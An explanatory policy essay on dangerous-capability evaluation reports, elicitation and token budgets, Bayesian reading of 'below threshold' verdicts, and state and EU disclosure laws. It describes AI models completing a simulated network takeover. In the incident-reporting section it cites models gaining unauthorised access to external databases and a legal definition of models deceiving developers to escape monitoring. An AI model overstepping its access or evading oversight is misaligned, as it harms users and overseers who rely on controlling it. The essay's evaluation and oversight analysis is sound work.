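# Do Mandatory Public Reports on Dangerous AI Capabilities Stay Informative?

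## What does a dangerous-capability report tell its reader?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial-intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Several of the companies that build the most capable models run these tests before releasing them and publish the results in documents called system cards, model cards or model reports. "Evaluation report" is the general name for all of these documents.

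Companies first published dangerous-capability reports voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk in new models, and other jurisdictions have adopted related duties. These duties are meant to let outsiders judge a model without running the tests themselves, but the company that writes the report also trains the model, picks the tests and earns money from the release. How much a report tells its reader therefore depends on how the company gets from running a test to the statement it publishes.

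### From the test to the published sentence

Biology offers a well-documented case. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes a score on a virology exam made up of multiple-choice questions that include images. The threat being considered is a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to produce a known pathogen but lacks a working virologist's know-how. A model that does well on the exam might supply some of that know-how.

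Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model can fail a virology exam by refusing questions it could have answered. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" copy without those safeguards. This is part of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that evaluators use to get a model's best performance.

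The reader then needs a baseline for the score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the exam, more than double the human expert average of 0.221. Without that comparison, 0.58 looks mediocre. Anthropic calls a result notable if it exceeds the expert average.

A developer judges a notable result against its safety framework, the standing document that sets out what the developer tests for, which results count as dangerous and how it will respond to them. The framework contains capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon with that potential.

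No exam score corresponds to either threshold, so someone has to judge what 0.58 on a multiple-choice test implies about what a person could do in a laboratory. Anthropic's stated confidence varies. In its executive summary it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Some pages later it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and after the exam results it concludes only that the capabilities "may cross" it. Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards in any case, so the difference has little practical effect. But journalists and officials will convey different degrees of certainty depending on which of these sentences they quote.

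Mythos 5.1 did well on automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic still judged it "below CB-2". In predicting and designing RNA sequences, the model beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. It also passed Anthropic's mark on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but insufficient and relied on sessions with experts, who found the model short of new ideas, weak in strategic judgment and prone to mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The verdict may well be right. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, accepts it but objects that it rests on the subjective ratings of what may be fewer than ten people.

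The cyber example is a simulated attack on a mock company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed the attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The human baseline is less reliable than the virology exam's because the 20 hours are an estimate.

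Elicitation here depends largely on the token budget, which is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the evaluator lets a model read and write before stopping the run. AISI found that no model could complete the simulated attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, and could not have told from them whether a model lacked the skill or had run out of tokens. Most tasks need fewer tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million. But a tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these include taking over a whole network.

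OpenAI's recent statements show how the last step works in this field. Under its safety framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* stated that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in a coming model called Astra. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the material in training (contamination), so it built a new set of 20 more recent vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, the model also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.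 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

"Below", "cannot rule out" and "meets" therefore differ in strength. "Meets" can rest on a demonstration. "Cannot rule out" may mean that the model came close, or only that the tests were too easy to settle the matter. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, under which developers would decide before testing which scores would "rule in" a capability and which would "rule out" one. A very low score on an easy test can rule out a capability, but a high score on the same test proves little.

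### What a report can have or lack

A report's figures and test conditions must first of all be accurate. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and six days later changed the description of one test from a limit of one million tokens to an unlimited budget. The correction was only a few words long, but the old wording had misled anyone who used it to judge how hard Anthropic had pushed the model. OpenAI likewise revised Astra's results on a medical benchmark 19 days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), because it had set up the test wrongly. Readers know of these changes because both companies logged them openly.

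A complete report gives readers what they need to interpret a result: the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the budget, the number of attempts, and the human comparison. It also includes the tests that came out badly. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit Cards* that even rigorous tests can mislead when a developer reports them selectively. They also ask developers to justify their choice of test, state what they assumed about the link between the test and the real world, and admit the limits. Without this reasoning, a report can list every score and still not explain why the developer judged the model to be "below threshold".

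Scores on the same exam can be hard to compare, even within one company. Anthropic recently updated its software for the virology exam. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider the deviations meaningful, which is fair, but the ranking of the two models on this exam depends on the software version. Comparing models from different companies is harder still. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) looked at three reports with results from the same virology exam and found that none included both labelled confidence intervals and a human baseline. One lacked the baseline, and the other two lacked the labelled intervals.

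Timeliness matters because a model can change while keeping the same name. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Mythos Preview finished the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the older checkpoint, so even an accurate report on the older one would have been out of date.

Finally, a report must be intelligible, meaning that its intended reader can find the important statement and understand what it refers to. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a headline score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", a mathematics benchmark. Tracing the score to its source shows that it is the accuracy on one portion of one 500-problem version of the benchmark. In Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the summary of findings opens by saying that Anthropic ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version of the model, but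 the description of methods two pages later says that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only copy. A specialist will work out what happened, but someone who reads only the summary will not.

That card runs to more than 200 pages, of which about 16 concern chemical and biological tests. Length does not guarantee any of the qualities above. A 200-page report that omits the token budget leaves the reader worse off than a single page that gives it. More pages bring more figures that can be wrong and more tests in in-house versions that nobody else runs. A longer report also takes longer to prepare, while the model goes on changing. It can list many scores without explaining how they led to the verdict, and it makes the decisive sentence harder to find. Readers who do not have a day to spend on it may even mistake its length for thoroughness.

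### How much one sentence should change a reader's mind

The purpose of all these qualities is to make a report informative. A report is informative to the extent that it should change a well-informed reader's estimate of what the model can do. A report that reassures everybody without good grounds is persuasive but not informative, because it changes estimates more than it should.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a number. Suppose that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Suppose also that the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. The remaining quantity is the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that it catches. If the report reads "below threshold", the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

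P(dangerous | below) = P(dangerous) × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [P(dangerous) × (1 − sensitivity) + P(harmless) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and reports correctly find no dangerous capability in 720 of the 800 safe ones. Strong elicitation catches 90% of the dangerous models and misses 20, so 20 of the 740 models with a clean report, or 2.7%, are dangerous. Weak elicitation catches only 50% and misses 100, which raises the share to 100 of 820, or 12.2%.

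| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass as "below threshold" | Harmless models that pass as "below threshold" | Chance of danger after reading "below threshold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (strong elicitation) | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 2.7% |
| 50% (weak elicitation) | 100 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 12.2% |
| 10% (no better than the false-alarm rate) | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 20% |

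A reader needs to know the test's sensitivity as well as its result, because the published sentence is the same in every row, yet it removes most of the reader's worry in the first and leaves the estimate unchanged in the last. A reader who assumes strong elicitation when it was weak will underestimate the danger by a factor of about four and a half. A reader who doesn't know which it was, and considers the two equally likely, should arrive at an estimate of 7.7%.

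The strength of elicitation matters less for interpreting an "above threshold" verdict. In the same example, that verdict raises the estimate to 69% under strong elicitation and to 56% under weak elicitation. When experts watch a model break out of a hardened browser, it hardly matters whether they gave it enough tokens. The details of elicitation matter most when a model is reported to be below the threshold, which is also when the developer has the least commercial reason to dwell on them.

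The figures in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A doctor can learn the sensitivity of a blood test by trying it on patients known to have the disease. Nobody has a set of AI models known to be capable of causing a catastrophe, so a reader has to infer sensitivity from the conditions of the test, such as whether the evaluators removed the safeguards, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 raise the same doubt about the budget for the RNA test, in which humans had two to three hours and the model had one million tokens and a two-hour limit on tool use. The reviewers price those tokens at $50 and the human labour at $150 to $250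 an hour. They estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, though at their own prices the human labour cost six to fifteen times as much as the tokens. They do not claim that a larger budget would have changed the verdict, and they could raise the doubt only because Anthropic published the budget.

### False, shaded, or honest about a weak test

A "below threshold" sentence can mislead in different ways, which call for different responses. A report is false if it contains an untrue statement, such as an altered score or a result from a test that nobody ran. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing of its diesel cars. Honest mistakes, such as stating the wrong token limit, also make a report false.

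Shading a report means choosing tests, wording, timing or omissions that give a more convenient impression than the full evidence would, and it can be done without a false statement. McCaslin and colleagues say that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI developer could test a model only with its safeguards switched on and publish the low scores. Every score would be correct, but the reader would learn little about what the model can do once somebody gets around the safeguards.

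A report can fully disclose a test's results and still provide little evidence if the test is weak. In its card, for example, Anthropic doubts that one of its tests, on designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis firms' screening, is a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work in biology, and it plans to drop the test. In some cases no affordable test would be strong enough. If a model produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average, an evaluator who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 90% chance of seeing none. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous in this way should lower that estimate only to 18.4% after a clean result, even if harmless models never produce such an answer.

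*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states a general theorem that when harm is rare enough, finding none in independent trials is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. How rare depends partly on how many trials the evaluator can run. The paper does not claim that any particular weapons category falls in that range, and it leaves open whether the limit applies to adaptive elicitation, in which each attempt builds on the last.

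These cases can look alike to a reader. Suppose a developer uses the strong test from the example above, which catches 90% of dangerous models, but reports half of all flagged models as "below threshold" by rerunning the test or reinterpreting the threshold. A reader who knew of this habit should put the chance of danger after a "below threshold" report at 12.6%. The figure was 12.2% for an honest developer with the weak test. Both reports leave the reader almost equally ill-informed, but fuller disclosure would expose only the first developer, because the second has already disclosed everything and needs a better test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limit in their own standard, which a report can satisfy even if the tests it describes are highly flawed, provided that outsiders can see the flaws.

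## What do the laws oblige developers to publish?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. It doesn't require any specific test or set a minimum for how hard developers must try to draw out the model's capabilities. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its wording. The European Union asks developers to send a fuller report to a regulator.

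### What California requires

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, bases developers' duties on computing power and revenue. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

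Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report need contain only seven items, none of which shows whether the model is dangerous: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil its safety framework. It may put all of this in a system card, so a document like Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 can serve as the statutory report.

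SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The cyberattack clause therefore seems not to cover a model that makes a human hacker far more effective, as long as the human stays in charge. The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which a developer could invoke for a model whose answers about a pathogen repeat the published literature.

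A large frontier developer must also publish its safety framework, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, and the risks of using a model inside the company. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently raise a threshold, release a model under the new threshold, and publish the revised framework a few weeks later.

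The Act then requires the developer to comply with whatever it has written. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, whereas companies could previously drop them without legal consequences. But the developer still writes the commitments and can word them vaguely, which makes them harder to violate.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and large developers may not mislead readers about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. That exception presumably protects a company that prints the wrong token limit and corrects it six days later, as Anthropic did. It may also protect a company that ran a weak test and sincerely believed the result, because it is hard to show that any particular token budget was unreasonable without an agreed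 standard for elicitation.

A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It also has to keep the unredacted information for five years, but the Act does not require it to file that information with the state. A developer has to explain only what it removes from a document, so if a summary never mentioned the token budget, there is no redaction to explain.

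A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

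### What the developer decides

The required summary covers assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework. An alarming result from an exploratory test outside the framework is not among the required contents, although hiding it might make some other statement misleading. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, but the Act does not specify where any threshold should lie. The developer must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it is allowed to involve none. It also describes its own criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Those criteria matter when a newer checkpoint doubles the success rate on a simulated network attack, as happened with Mythos Preview.

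The Act does not mention elicitation. Suppose a developer runs AISI's simulated attack with a budget of 10 million tokens, too few for any model to finish, and publishes the sentence "The model did not complete the attack." This is a true summary of the result, which the Act requires the developer to publish. The developer could leave out the budget, which readers need to judge how reassuring the result is, and still cover everything on the statutory list. A challenge would have to rest on the ban on misleading statements.

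The Act also does not say how long or detailed a summary must be. It encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the operative sections contain no standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged this before the final vote. Its *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September, explains that the bill only requires developers to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also criticizes existing model cards for varying so widely in depth that some models can look safer than others for no good reason. The bill gives the largest developers a common list of topics to cover but does little to make their coverage equally detailed.

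### What legislators took out

SB 53 followed a much stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024. That bill would have made developers assess whether a model could cause critical harm, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of it, and required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Among other objections, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, who recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation in a June 2025 report. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put some of those recommendations into law.

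Legislators weakened even this milder bill before passing it. The committee's analysis lists their concessions to the bill's opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the Act does not protect outside auditors or red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

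The loss of the separate definition of dangerous capabilities is less noticeable but affects the content of reports more directly. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which examined the August version of the bill, lists "dangerous capability" among the defined terms. The September amendments folded the term into "catastrophic risk". A capability is something the model can do, while the risk also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards hold. A developer that reports on risk can therefore conclude that the risk is low because its safeguards are good, and say little about what would happen if somebody got around them.

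Even after the change, a framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a finding about capabilities should normally feed into the published summary. Anthropic's card includes separate verdicts on its capability thresholds, and presumably would under either wording. But a developer who prefers to discuss only overall risk now has more room to do so.

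### What goes only to officials

The amendments also made one kind of report confidential. The August text had a provision on publishing assessments of the risks that arise when a company uses a model internally, before or without releasing it. Under the enacted law, a large frontier developer instead sends a summary of any such assessment to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know.

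Reports to officials may provide the most timely information in the system. According to the committee's analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models. A company could use a model internally for months without telling the public anything about it. One reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of an unreleased model's abilities could help thieves and competitors. But here too the Act requires only summaries, and only of assessments that the company has chosen to make, so officials may not learn much more than the public does later.

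Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are likewise exempt from the public-records law. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about them.

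The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or loss of control over the model, but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially increased risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November review of how California should implement the law, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such a break-in need not count as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt and the model has not deceived its developer.

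### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

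The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's list of report contents almost word for word. It requires slightly more in the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The most important difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and it may adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without passing another law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over the content of reports.

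Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Illinois General Assembly) is the only one of the three state laws to require annual independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency.

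The auditor judges compliance with the Illinois Act, which, like California's law, sets no standard for the tests. An audit can therefore establish that a company ran the tests its framework promised, but not necessarily that the tests were good. The audited duties also include the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor may have to decide whether a published summary gives a fair impression. The Act also requires summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help outsiders compare models if developers report comparable figures.

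The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is less clear. The Act requires the framework from 1 January 2028 but sets no separate date for the reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects most provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits later. Another law firm, McDermott, put transparency reporting in 2028 in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill. The later date makes more sense for the risk summaries, because they describe assessments made under a framework that need not exist before then. The basic items, such as intended uses, could be due earlier.

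The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. This requirement applies by default to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code or in some other way. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

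Developers who sign the code must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. The report sets out how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers also give the office unredacted access to their safety frameworks. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a framework must justify the company's risk tiers and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Every update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A silent change is a material change that the developer's own account of a revision does not identify. The changelog requirement makes such a change a clearer breach than in California, where the developer must justify a material modification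 but need not list what it altered. But the AI Act requires the office to keep what it receives confidential.

| Law or code | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework; report with summaries of risk assessments and results; explanations of redactions | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, with a framework "in detail"; list of registered developers | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports |
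| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | The same documents as in California, with machine-readable summaries; redacted audit report; list of registered developers | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice (enforcement of the underlying rules since August 2026) | What the developer itself publishes | Full model report; unredacted framework; serious-incident reports |

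In the United States, the public gets a document that may or may not be detailed, and the state gets little more information about a released model. In Europe, officials receive a fuller account, but outside researchers have less chance to check the officials' judgement.

These arrangements may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he said Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation. In November, Singer and colleagues described the federal government as still working through the same questions. They also listed how much detail frameworks must include among the choices California faces in implementing its law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any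 changes to the Act's main definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Disclosure without prescribed tests

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the California working group. Singer and colleagues explain that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Mandatory disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later, because lawmakers may entrench bad methods if they prescribe them too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. The working group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it.

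Recent experience with testing supports this caution. If California had written a testing budget of 10 million tokens into law in 2025, companies could now comply by running a test that fails to detect a model's ability to take over a whole network. If the same law had required a virology exam, that exam would still be required long after the best models had outscored human experts.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and made a commercial argument for it. In a letter that the committee's analysis reproduces, the company warned that developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A legal minimum would stop rivals from gaining an advantage that way. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, because it already published such reports and the law would burden it less than a competitor that did not. The argument is still sound for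 whether reports exist, but weaker for their quality, since a competitor can meet the minimum with a much thinner document.

The main objection to SB 53 is that it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives no official the power to inspect a model or order a test. The state can review incident reports, hear from whistleblowers and sue, but these all depend on someone inside the company speaking up or on a problem already visible from outside. The legislature removed the audits that would have allowed routine checks. Singer and colleagues broadly support California's approach but accept that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the original working group and has since joined Anthropic. These ties are a reason to read their optimism with some care, though their concession about evaluation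 runs against the industry's interest in light oversight.

In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued, by contrast, that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also argued that the revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their point about coverage is a good one. A developer that earned $400 million last year must publish only the seven basic items, even though its lower revenue doesn't make its model any less dangerous.

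There is a strong case against prescribing tests, but it doesn't apply to requiring developers to describe the tests they chose. A requirement to report the token budget, the number of attempts, the human baseline and whether the safeguards were on would not go out of date as quickly as one that fixed those details. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard already covers details of this kind for chemical and biological testing. California would probably have to amend its law to require them, but New York's new office could consider doing so under its existing rulemaking power.

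## Why would a developer shade a report it must publish?

California lets the developer choose the tests and most of the wording, so a report's content depends partly on what the developer stands to gain. According to an old argument in economics, a company with private information about its product would reveal it voluntarily, because customers treat silence as an admission that something is wrong. If that is right, the developer's discretion should hardly matter, and the law is unnecessary.

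### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100. Only the seller knows how many are inside, but buyers can count them afterwards, so they would catch a lie. He can still say something true but vague, such as "at least six". If the box held seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number. Grossman shows that the argument holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the strongest reason to mislead.

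The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose five developers have danger scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is safest, and readers know the range but not who has which score. Readers assume the average, 3, for any developer that stays silent. The developers with a 1 and a 2 publish to show they are safer than that. The average of the remaining three is 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes too, and then the one with a 4. Only the developer of the most dangerous model is still silent, so readers can infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

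*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but not falsify it. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, he assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. On this view, a mandate only adds costs. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, lists eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong. AI developers and their readers violate several of these assumptions.

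### Why the argument fails for AI

Disclosure is free in Grossman's example. In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, it has a cost, for instance because competitors can use the information. Investors then cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or news too modest to justify the cost, as Zhu explains in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*. An AI developer that publishes its test methods in full may help a rival, and publishing the methods of biology tests may also help an attacker. A developer that leaves out the details of a test may therefore be protecting the public or hiding how easy the test was.

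Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that managers also withhold information that would cost the company nothing to release, because investors don't know whether they have any. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, that developers run a perfect test on 60% of each kind, and that they publish only reassuring results. Readers then see no results for 520 models: all 200 dangerous ones and the 320 safe ones that nobody tested. Since readers can't tell which of these developers found a danger and which never tested, silence should raise their estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 38%, far from the certainty that unravelling would produce.

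The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Every buyer prefers more apples, but a high score on a hacking test worries a regulator and attracts a customer who wants a capable model. A developer that stays silent could therefore be hiding either a low score or a high one. Even where everyone agrees, the best performers sometimes keep quiet. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings.

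A developer with a comparatively safe model may also stay silent to keep customers from thinking about biological weapons. Dranove and Jin similarly note that all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others, because the information would have reduced demand for the whole industry.

Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and in a laboratory game many did not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI reports get very little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a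 model could do.

These failures are a good argument for requiring publication, but they don't show that the required reports will be informative, because Grossman's result also depends on statements that a buyer can check. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A statement that a model is "below threshold" is closer to the doctor's claim unless the developer also publishes the test conditions and the reasoning.

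### How an honest report can mislead

A developer with a duty to publish can't stay silent, but it still decides what information to generate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse this kind of choice in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge, who knows how he designed it and why. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of lecture notes, recommends this approach for studying mandatory reporting because the sender chooses a source of information in advance and must then report whatever it produces.

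The numbers in the published example carry over directly to AI. Suppose that readers think a new model has a 30% chance of being safe, and accept its release if a report raises their estimate to at least 50%. Acceptance could mean that customers buy access or that officials see no reason to intervene. A 50% standard is far too lax for catastrophic risks, but it matches the example. The developer wants its model accepted whether or not it is safe.

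Without a test, readers reject every model. With a perfect test, they accept the 300 safe models out of 1,000. The developer does best with a test that all 300 safe models pass and that three sevenths of the 700 dangerous ones, another 300, pass as well. Of the 600 models that pass, exactly half are safe, so readers accept them all:

P(safe | pass) = 0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%

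| Test | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Models that readers accept | Chance that an accepted model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | – |
| Perfect | 300 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the developer if readers require 50% | 300 of 300 | 300 of 700 | 60% | 50% |
| Best for the developer if readers require 95% | 300 of 300 | about 16 of 700 | 32% | 95% |

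The developer has doubled its acceptance rate without saying anything false. Readers know that 70% of models are dangerous and that the developer designed the test to persuade them, yet they are right, by their own standard, to accept 60% of models. If the test passed a larger share of the dangerous models, readers would no longer accept a model because it passed.

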